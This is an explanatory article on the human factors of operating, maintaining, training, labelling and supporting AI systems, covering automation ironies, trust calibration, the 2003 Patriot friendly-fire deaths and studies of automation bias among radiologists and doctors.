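# Human factors of the people who operate, maintain, train and support AI systems

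## The people who operate, maintain, train and support AI systems

Human factors is the study of how people's abilities and limits affect the design and use of systems. Engineers have known its principles since the 1950s, long before artificial intelligence (AI) reached hospitals and cockpits, and many of its central ideas come from process plants and aircraft. Like those older machines, an AI system needs people to operate and maintain it, train its users and answer their questions. A system that learns from examples also needs people to supply them.

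### One hospital, five roles

Radiology, the reading of medical images, is a useful example of who these people are because so much medical AI is made for it. According to *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*, nearly 80% of the more than 1,200 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by April 2026 were for radiology. Suppose a hospital uses an AI detection aid for mammograms, the breast X-rays that screening programmes use to look for cancer. The aid scores each image and flags those that score above a threshold.

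An operator uses or supervises an AI system while it does its job. A radiologist who reads an image that the system has flagged is an operator, and this is already ordinary work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 119 radiologists at 12 German sites, who chose whether to use AI support. Between July 2021 and February 2023, the programme screened 463,094 women, 260,739 of them with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other. The groups may have differed in other ways, since AI support was not assigned at random.

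The operator depends on people whom the patient never meets. A maintainer, in this case an engineer, watches the aid's performance, installs updates and decides when it can go back into service after a fault. An instructor teaches the radiologists what the aid can and can't do. A labeller marks where mammograms do and don't show cancer, so that the developer can train or retrain the model. The labeller may well be a radiologist too, and may never visit the hospital. Support staff run the help desk, where they take calls when flags stop appearing and pass the reports to someone who can act on them.

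Hospitals have found that much of the effort of introducing AI goes into these less visible jobs. In 2023 NHS England funded 12 networks, covering 66 NHS Trusts (the bodies that run public hospitals), to bring in AI for chest diagnostics. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, an evaluation based on 51 interviews, found that the work took longer than expected. Teams had to connect the tools to varied IT systems, settle local governance and train staff who had heavy clinical workloads, limited knowledge of AI and worries about how to use the tools properly. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, about a tool for spotting spinal fractures, notes that most studies have looked at the clinical performance of models and few at problems with IT and information governance.

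The word "trainer" has two meanings, which causes some confusion. In a hospital or a regiment, a trainer teaches people to use equipment. In machine learning, a trainer can also be someone who supplies the labels, ratings or corrections from which a system learns. Both jobs matter for safety, but mistakes in labelling can affect more people. A poor lesson leaves one class of radiologists with a mistaken idea of an AI aid, whereas a batch of wrong labels can expose every radiologist who uses the aid to the same error. The terms "instructor" and "labeller" distinguish the two jobs.

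### Human factors integration

Armed forces have tried for four decades to design for most of these people together. *Human factors integration in complex systems* (Almazrouei, Camelia and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Army started a programme called MANPRINT in the mid-1980s to bring human factors systematically into equipment development, and how the US Navy, the US Air Force and the UK Ministry of Defence modelled their own programmes on it. The practice is called human factors integration in the UK and "human systems integration" in the US Air Force's handbook.

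Human factors integration is based on the view that a military capability consists of people and equipment together. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 2* (2024) points out that even "uninhabited" systems need people to operate, maintain and support them. Human factors supplies knowledge about people, and human factors engineering applies that knowledge to a design. Human factors integration is a management process that builds on both, in which a project team identifies, tracks and resolves the risks and issues that concern people over the life of the system.

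The ministry divides the subject into five domains:

- Personnel: how many people the system needs, and with what physical and mental characteristics. The hospital has to ask whether it would have enough radiologists on a day when the aid is out of service.
- Training: the knowledge and skill that operators, maintainers and support staff need across the full range of working conditions.
- Human factors engineering: the fit between the design and the people, including the division of tasks between person and machine. Where the flag appears on the radiologist's screen, and when, belongs here.
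- System safety and health hazards: the risk of death, injury or illness to people who come into contact with the system, whether it is working normally or not.
- Organisational and social: the structure of the organisation and its ways of working, such as who may switch the aid off.

A decision in one domain can easily affect another. For example, more automation may change the number of staff a unit needs, and a smaller staff changes what each person must know.

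The companion directive, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 1* (2021), makes the process compulsory in defence acquisition and counts operators, maintainers, trainers and support personnel among the "end users" of a capability. "Trainers" here means people who teach, so a labeller who never uses the finished system is not obviously an end user, and a project team could follow the directive in good faith and still overlook labellers. In health care, the University of York's *Safer AI in healthcare* describes a white paper with eight human factors principles, including workload, automation bias (using a system's output in place of one's own checking) and training. The principles treat clinician, tool and setting as one system, but none of the eight headings is maintenance.

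Systems can fail or underperform when designers don't account for the people who use them. Almazrouei and colleagues give the example of the US Army's Stinger missile, whose early design assumed that the soldier firing it would perform perfectly. In service it achieved half the performance its designers had expected. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which received new flight-control software without a training requirement for pilots certified on the previous model; 346 people died in two crashes. Having human factors practices on paper doesn't guarantee that they are followed. When Almazrouei and colleagues interviewed twelve people at a company that develops missiles, they found significant gaps in formal human factors training, little about human factors in project specifications, and inconsistent involvement of end users. Twelve interviews at one firm can't show how common these problems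 are, but people in the field have long complained about them.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper, is the best-known account of why automation makes the human role harder. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks amount to checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

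Operators need practice to keep the skills required for taking over from a machine. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine do the job may perform like a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. An operator who must step in at once also has no time to build a current picture of the plant. Under manual control, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

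Operators usually take over from automation when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than average despite their lack of practice. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

She thought watching was close to impossible, though it looks easier. Even a motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper difficulty is that the operator has to judge whether the automatic system's decisions are right, when the plant installed it because it decides better or faster than a person.

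Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that was not feasible, practise on simulators.

Bainbridge's paper reasons from other people's studies, and not every step applies to hospitals. Her hardest cases involve seconds or minutes, and she accepted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A radiologist can look at an image again. A detection aid also doesn't take away the routine work as long as a radiologist still reads every image unaided as well. But AI could take over some of that reading, which would also leave radiologists with less practice. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's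 mammography system, replacing the second of two human readers with the AI cut reading time by 32% in a simulation. *Ironies of Generative AI* has since applied Bainbridge's argument to office tasks to explain why some people lose productivity when they write or program with AI tools.

### How much the person still does

How far Bainbridge's argument applies depends on how much of the task is automated. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into four levels, from 0 to 3, summarised in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026). Issue 02 of the agency's Concept Paper, from March 2024, splits each of Levels 1 to 3 in two and defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

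| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | No rating | |
| 1A | Helps the user gather and analyse information | Full | Organising incoming information for the user |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends |
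| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction; the user can check and override everything | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions fairly independently, and shares tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user steps in for safety, after an alert | Limited | One person supervising a fleet of drones |
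| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | |

On this scale, the mammography aid is at Level 1 because the radiologist makes the decision. Guidance for Level 3 is still being drafted. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03, which explores operations in which the human is remote or absent, and accepted comments until August.

The scale is limited as a measure of safety because it ranks what the person is allowed to do, not what they are able to do, which was Bainbridge's question. A pilot has full authority at both Level 1A and Level 2A, but at 2A the pilot may be watching a machine fly, a job she thought people do badly. EASA itself warns in its 2026 paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Each system's level is also fixed at the highest one it reaches, even if the system hands back far more of the work when part of it fails.

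### How learned systems differ from earlier automation

In the plants Bainbridge describes, an alarm trips at a value that an engineer chose, and a maintainer who wonders why it tripped can look that value up. Nobody writes such a rule for a detection aid trained by supervised learning. Labellers mark a set of images, and an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with their labels and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. The resulting parameters are a large set of numbers that no one can read as instructions.

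A learned system's errors follow no visible rule. A radiologist who sees an AI aid miss one faint tumour can't easily work out what it will miss next. Conventional programs puzzle their users too, but an engineer can usually trace the fault to a line of code. Aviation safety assessment relies on this. EASA explains that such assessment treats only hardware as liable to random failure, assigns no reliability figure to software as such, and depends on disciplined development to keep errors out. Machine learning models are statistical and complex, which limits how well anyone can predict their behaviour. Bainbridge had asked that automatic systems fail obviously, and that a computer under human supervision decide by methods the operator can follow. A learned system may do neither. Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and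 what is likely to come next), takes up the point in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply and adds new ones, including that AI makes its own limitations hard for users to see.

An AI system's behaviour also changes with the data. The study of Google's mammography system first ran the AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services, where it caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then installed it at 12 sites and ran it on 9,266 live cases, without letting it influence care. The live data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging. When such a change comes after deployment and alters performance, engineers call it drift, and it can happen even if nobody has changed the software. The radiologist might notice only that the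 system flags more cases than before, or fewer.

Developers change AI systems deliberately through updates, which commercial mammography models receive regularly, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Older software was updated too, and the 737 MAX shows the danger of changing a system without training its operators for the change. Release notes are less helpful for a learned model, because retraining can alter which cases it gets wrong without any change that a developer could list. In aviation, EASA proposes to rule out systems that keep learning while in service. According to Halldale's trade-press report *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says that learning should happen offline and that new versions should be introduced through controlled, documented changes. With releases like these, maintainers at least know when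 to start checking, and instructors have a reason to retrain radiologists, since some of what they learned about the old version's mistakes may no longer hold.

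## Matching trust to what the system can do

A radiologist who uses a detection aid, or a new version of it, for a few months forms an idea of when to trust it. She may trust it too much and accept its mistakes, or she may dismiss correct flags.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 paper by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, set out the vocabulary that much later research uses. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on a flag or leaving the autopilot on. Trustworthiness is how well the system can do what the user needs.

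Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. By the same logic, an overworked radiologist might accept flags she doubts because she has no time to check them. Behaviour alone is therefore an unreliable measure of trust.

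Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Lee and See call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. A user can be well calibrated on average and still go wrong in particular cases, so they add some finer notions:

- Resolution is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time on one type of image and 60% on another. A radiologist who puts the figures at 80% and 75% has poor resolution.
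- Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions or modes. A radiologist might trust the aid to find specks of calcium but not to find faint masses.
- Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes over time, for example a drop in performance after the hospital buys a new scanner.

People base their trust on what a system has done (its performance), how it works (its process) and what its designers meant it for (its purpose). Lee and See report that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A radiologist can't inspect the workings of a learned system, so she has to rely heavily on its record, and one glaring miss may reduce her trust more than it should.

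A 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley calls the corresponding behaviours misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is neglect or underuse of it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. As an example of disuse, they describe how some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

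False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers often cause them by ignoring how rare the condition is. If six of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and an aid flags five of those six along with 5% of the healthy women, about 50 of its 55 flags are false. A radiologist who finds no cancer in ten of every eleven flagged women may well stop checking the flags carefully, even though the aid catches most of the cancers.

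### Counting reliance

The most direct way to measure reliance is to give people cases with known answers and count what they do with the AI's output. In the table, a user sees 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 85 of them.

| | User follows the AI | User rejects the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 80 (final answer right) | 5 (final answer wrong) | 85 |
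| AI is wrong | 10 (final answer wrong) | 5 (final answer right) | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one. The pair therefore gets 80 + 5 = 85 cases right, the same as the AI would have scored alone. The user caught a third of the AI's errors, but this did not raise the score because she also overruled the AI in an equal number of cases where it was right.

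The overall rate of following, 90%, is a poor measure of calibration, because calibration depends on which outputs people reject. A second user could also follow 90 outputs but reject ten wrong ones, and the user and system together would score 95. If a third user rejected ten right ones instead, the score would be 75.

A user improves on the AI only if she rejects more wrong outputs than right ones, and this gets harder as the AI improves. If an AI is right in 990 cases out of 1,000, a user who mistakenly overrules 1% of its right answers adds about ten errors, so she has to catch all ten of the AI's errors just to break even. Mistakes are seldom equally serious, though, which this count ignores. A hospital might greatly value a user who catches five missed cancers but orders five unnecessary follow-up scans, even though the number of errors stays the same.

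Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, turn such counts into a single measure, which is the reward a team would have earned by making the best decision every time minus the reward it did earn. At one point per correct case, the pair in the table loses 15 points. They also trained an algorithm to indicate whose opinion to follow in each case, and it raised rewards by 10 to 38% on three datasets from earlier experiments. Nobody made live decisions with its advice, so the gain shows how much better the choices could have been if people had followed it, and they might not have.

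Henrique and Santos measure reliance instead of trust because there is no settled way to measure trust itself. They therefore count any lost point as misplaced trust, even if the user was tired or short of time. Lee and See had warned against confusing the two.

Questionnaires are meant to measure the attitude itself. The Trust in AI Scale, for example, has 30 questions and gives an overall score. But a high score can only be judged good or bad by comparing it with the system's performance, and people's answers can be a poor guide to what they do. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to identify people inclined to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while people with low scores detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest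 that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

### What improves calibration

An obvious remedy is to display the AI's confidence beside each answer. According to Henrique and Santos, a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that this can help users calibrate their trust, but it did not improve their final decisions. Users may reject a doubtful output when they see that the AI's confidence is low, but this doesn't help if they find the same cases hard and their own answers are no better.

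Explanations of an AI system's output can increase trust without reliably improving decisions, as in earlier studies reviewed by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. People can take an explanation meant to help them look for errors as a reason to agree. Detailed explanations can also burden busy clinicians, who may then accept the AI's answer by default, according to a literature review by Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*.

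Making users commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's has better support. Ventura and colleagues report that it reduces reliance on wrong advice and can also improve the combined performance of person and AI. The method takes longer, though, because the user does the whole task on every case. It also complicates measurement. Researchers like to collect a first answer because it shows whether the AI changed the person's mind, but asking for it may itself reduce reliance.

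Ventura and colleagues tested a different remedy, telling people in advance about the AI's limitations. In October 2025 they recruited 418 adults in the UK, most with no special knowledge of skin cancer, and showed each of them 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Participants rated each prediction for trust and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

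The introduction had five versions. One group saw no example predictions, while others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, although the lesion was the same. The researchers then compared people's ratings with six benchmarks of the AI's performance.

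Only the group that learned about the weakness differed with any consistency from the group with no examples. It differed in three of six comparisons for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy, but not on the Trust in AI Scale once the researchers allowed for people's prior attitudes. These results modestly support disclosing limitations. The group that saw the same kinds of example without the warning didn't differ significantly from either group, so the examples may have contributed to the effect.

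Which 15 cases people saw seemed to matter more than the introduction. The cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the benchmarks, and the introduction added about 3%. The 31% figure is probably inflated, because most of the benchmarks depended on which cases a person saw. Even if everybody had given a rating of 70%, the distances would still have varied from one set of cases to another. The cases accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in the raw trust ratings.

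Ventura and colleagues didn't find that calibration improved over the 15 cases either, but this is weak evidence because their statistical models of calibration over time didn't fit reliably. Participants also rated predictions without having to act on them. A patient deciding whether to see a doctor might be more careful, or more easily frightened.

Correcting the system's output during use may do more than explaining it. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks that continually compares estimates of the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Over 15 sessions and 144 recorded steps, corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases where the user trusted the system too much, although the design had prescribed explanations for such cases. Six cases are very few, there was no control group, and the trustworthiness estimate depended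 on an observer's judgements. The gap can also narrow either because the system's estimated trustworthiness rises or because the user's trust falls.

### Air traffic controllers and their tools

Fifteen cases give a person little chance to learn how a system behaves, whereas air traffic controllers have years to do so. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed controllers at work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed them about those observations. The controllers depend on software, including tools that use the clearances they have issued to detect conflicts between aircraft, and could not handle today's traffic without it.

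But they don't let the tools dictate their work. They learn from experience and from colleagues to recognise the unusual cases in which a tool needs checking. They know something about how each tool works, and when in doubt they compare its output with another tool's. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone for a decision. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has high specificity.

Controllers treat one another similarly. They use shortcuts and leave some things unsaid with colleagues whose style they know well. But they are more formal with newly qualified controllers, stating their intentions explicitly and relying on the training and validation system to guarantee a basic standard.

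Procter and Rouncefield's three-page paper gives no count of controllers or tool errors, so it can't show how often these habits catch a mistake. It does describe what calibrating trust requires in practice, and much of that would be harder with a learned system. A controller supervising an AI agent may not understand how it works, and may have no second tool that works out the answer in a different way. Procter and Rouncefield argue that the agent's interface should help controllers adjust their trust in real time, so that they don't have to do all the adapting themselves.

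### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its role in the 2003 Iraq war was to defend against ballistic missiles, though crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. It classified targets by criteria that engineers had programmed, not criteria learned from data. But operators of AI systems may face the same situation as Patriot crews, who had about a minute to act on a computer's classification.

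In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The descending Tornado met the computer's criteria for such missiles, which were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

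The crew had few ways to check this classification. According to MIT Technology Review, their console showed the computer's conclusions as icons. They could look for a reply from the aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe") system, which answers a coded radio query. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure, and it didn't reply. The battery could send the encrypted query, but it hadn't loaded the codes for an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used.

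The lack of a reply to the crew's IFF check was also poor confirmation that the computer was right, because the computer already used a missing IFF response as one of the characteristics for identifying a hostile missile.

Other units might have supplied independent information, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew reached their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

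US Central Command's investigation concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement when they fired (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The RAF inquiry named those rules among the contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the IFF failures, the routing of aircraft and the crew's training. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It trained them to recognise general types of threat but paid little attention to false alarms.

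Patriot also misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls. The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence units shared too little information. Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators who had learned to trust its software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but the war brought nine missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. A system that misread only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile would have presented about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

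*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports a July 2003 briefing in which the Army said that control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007), who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, traces the deaths to decisions that designers and commanders had made years earlier. Hawley's account starts with automation introduced without due regard for its effects on people, which Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army did not fully fix the problem or cover it in operator training. Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the Army had trained them to do.

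Crews overtrusted Patriot's ability to tell missiles from aircraft. The system was worse at this than at hitting ballistic missiles, where the Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. The Army had encouraged crews to trust the whole system, when they needed to trust its ability to hit missiles but doubt its ability to identify them. Crews couldn't have discovered this difference from the console, and the people who had seen the test results didn't teach it to them.

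The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. Control alone would have done little for the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down could already have held fire but had no good reason to. More time and an independent source of information might have saved it. Waiting is also dangerous, because a crew that hesitates over a real anti-radiation missile may be killed by it.

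### Should designers aim at trust at all?

If a second source of information would have helped the Patriot crew more than better-judged trust, perhaps designers should build systems whose outputs people can check instead of trying to adjust how much users trust them. For example, a radiologist can examine a suspicious spot marked by a detection aid, but if the aid gives just a risk score for the whole breast, she can only decide whether to believe it.

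Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, criticise trust calibration on broader grounds. They point out that following an AI's advice is only one way to handle uncertainty, and that a person can also wait, apply a rule or ask someone else. Calibration also requires a known right answer, a stable standard and a fixed set of options. They imagine a hiker in fog whose AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path. She takes it, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and injures her head. Her trust matched what the tool could do, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about.

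Benk and Sokol's criticism applies less to many of the systems that operators supervise. The question of whether a radar track is a missile or a Tornado jet has a right answer, and so, eventually, does the question of whether a mammogram shows cancer. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems like these. Their objection applies better to questions such as whether a frail patient should have surgery, where people may disagree about the goal and nobody can say whether the advice was right.

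The case for checkable outputs is stronger, and the example of the air traffic controllers supports it, since much of their skill lies in comparing sources. But checking can't replace trust entirely. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance where a system is too complex to understand fully, and that it takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical. Someone still has to decide which outputs to check, and that decision depends on how far they trust the rest. A radiologist can easily recheck a spot that an aid has marked, but rechecking every image it passed as normal would use up the time the aid was supposed to save.

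## Why people miss or accept a system's errors

A radiologist who doesn't recheck the images an aid passed as normal will miss any cancer the aid missed. She may also look carefully at an image and still accept the aid's wrong answer. Human factors researchers distinguish three problems: automation bias, complacency and the vigilance decrement.

### Judging, sampling and sustained attention

Automation bias is a failure of judgement in which a person relies on the system's output instead of checking for herself, even when other information in front of her contradicts it. Complacency is a failure of sampling, in which a person checks the system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. The vigilance decrement is a failure of sustained attention, so people detect fewer rare events as a long watch goes on. It appears in jobs as different as process control, semi-automated train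 driving and detecting cyber intrusions.

All three can lead an operator to miss the same fault. For example, a control room operator might not realize that an automatic valve has stuck shut. If he was busy with another task and hadn't looked at the display for too long, he was complacent. If he had been watching for an hour and missed the change, his attention had probably lapsed. If he saw the pressure rising but believed the panel that showed the valve as open, that was automation bias. The cause matters because shorter watches may help an operator whose attention lapses but won't help one who believes a faulty panel despite other evidence.

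The resulting errors are of two kinds. An error of commission is following a wrong output, such as recalling a healthy woman for tests because the aid marked a harmless spot. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the aid did not mark. Omissions are probably harder to guard against, since the screen shows nothing to question.

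### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, who also developed the complacency questionnaire, ran the best-known experiment on complacency in 1993. People in a flight simulation did some tasks by hand while an automated system handled another, and they had to notice when the automation failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were much worse than the others at detecting its failures.

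When people only had to monitor, however, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This suggests that the people with several tasks could have spotted the failures but were attending to something else, which is complacency rather than a lapse of vigilance. Failures come far more often in a laboratory than in a working plant, so the result doesn't refute Bainbridge's view that monitoring is close to impossible.

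*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment that showed automation bias. According to Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computerised aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Students without it outperformed those who had it, and the aid made some of its users worse at noticing information available from the instruments.

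The students used a simple simulator, had little at stake, and hadn't spent years learning to read instruments. More recent experiments have tested professionals on tasks much closer to their own work.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They graded the images on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. The system suggested the right category for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It suggested a wrong category for 12 of the other 40.

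| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers didn't compare these readings with readings done without AI. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions raising scores, rather than wrong ones lowering them. The system was also wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than one in clinical use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the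 effect is in routine screening.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing comparison and used a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed 14 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 healthy women.

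On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixated slightly less often on these cases with AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

Readers unexpectedly did better with AI on healthy women whose images it had falsely marked. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% on those cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose images carried three marks with suspicion scores between 10% and 35%. Six of ten readers wanted to recall her when reading without AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone by the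 second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. The experiment can't rule this out because every reader did the unaided round first.

Another eye-tracking study, announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), found that AI improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them give more attention to suspicious areas. The two findings are compatible. Radiologists who give more attention to the areas AI marks have less for the rest of the image, so they may overlook a cancer that the AI has left unmarked.

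Experience seems to protect people better from an AI's false marks than from its missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. In some scans, the AI had wrongly marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study could also dismiss false marks, but they still missed cancers that the AI had not marked. Both studies are small, so this pattern needs confirmation.

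### Doctors and chatbots

A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can give a doctor a complete diagnosis in fluent prose, which takes more work to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

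Doctors who were given ChatGPT recommendations containing errors scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger, because half the cases contained no errors and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The errors affected these doctors even though they had taken the course. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

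In some settings, though, people are more likely to reject correct AI advice than to accept incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this in both groups it tested, cadets at the US Military Academy and 1,592 members of the public. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials. Doctors may also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

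Automation bias may also be weaker in real jobs than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the other nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and wanted to finish quickly. The newer medical experiments tested professionals on familiar kinds of task, but no patient depended on their answers.

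The problem also occurs with human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

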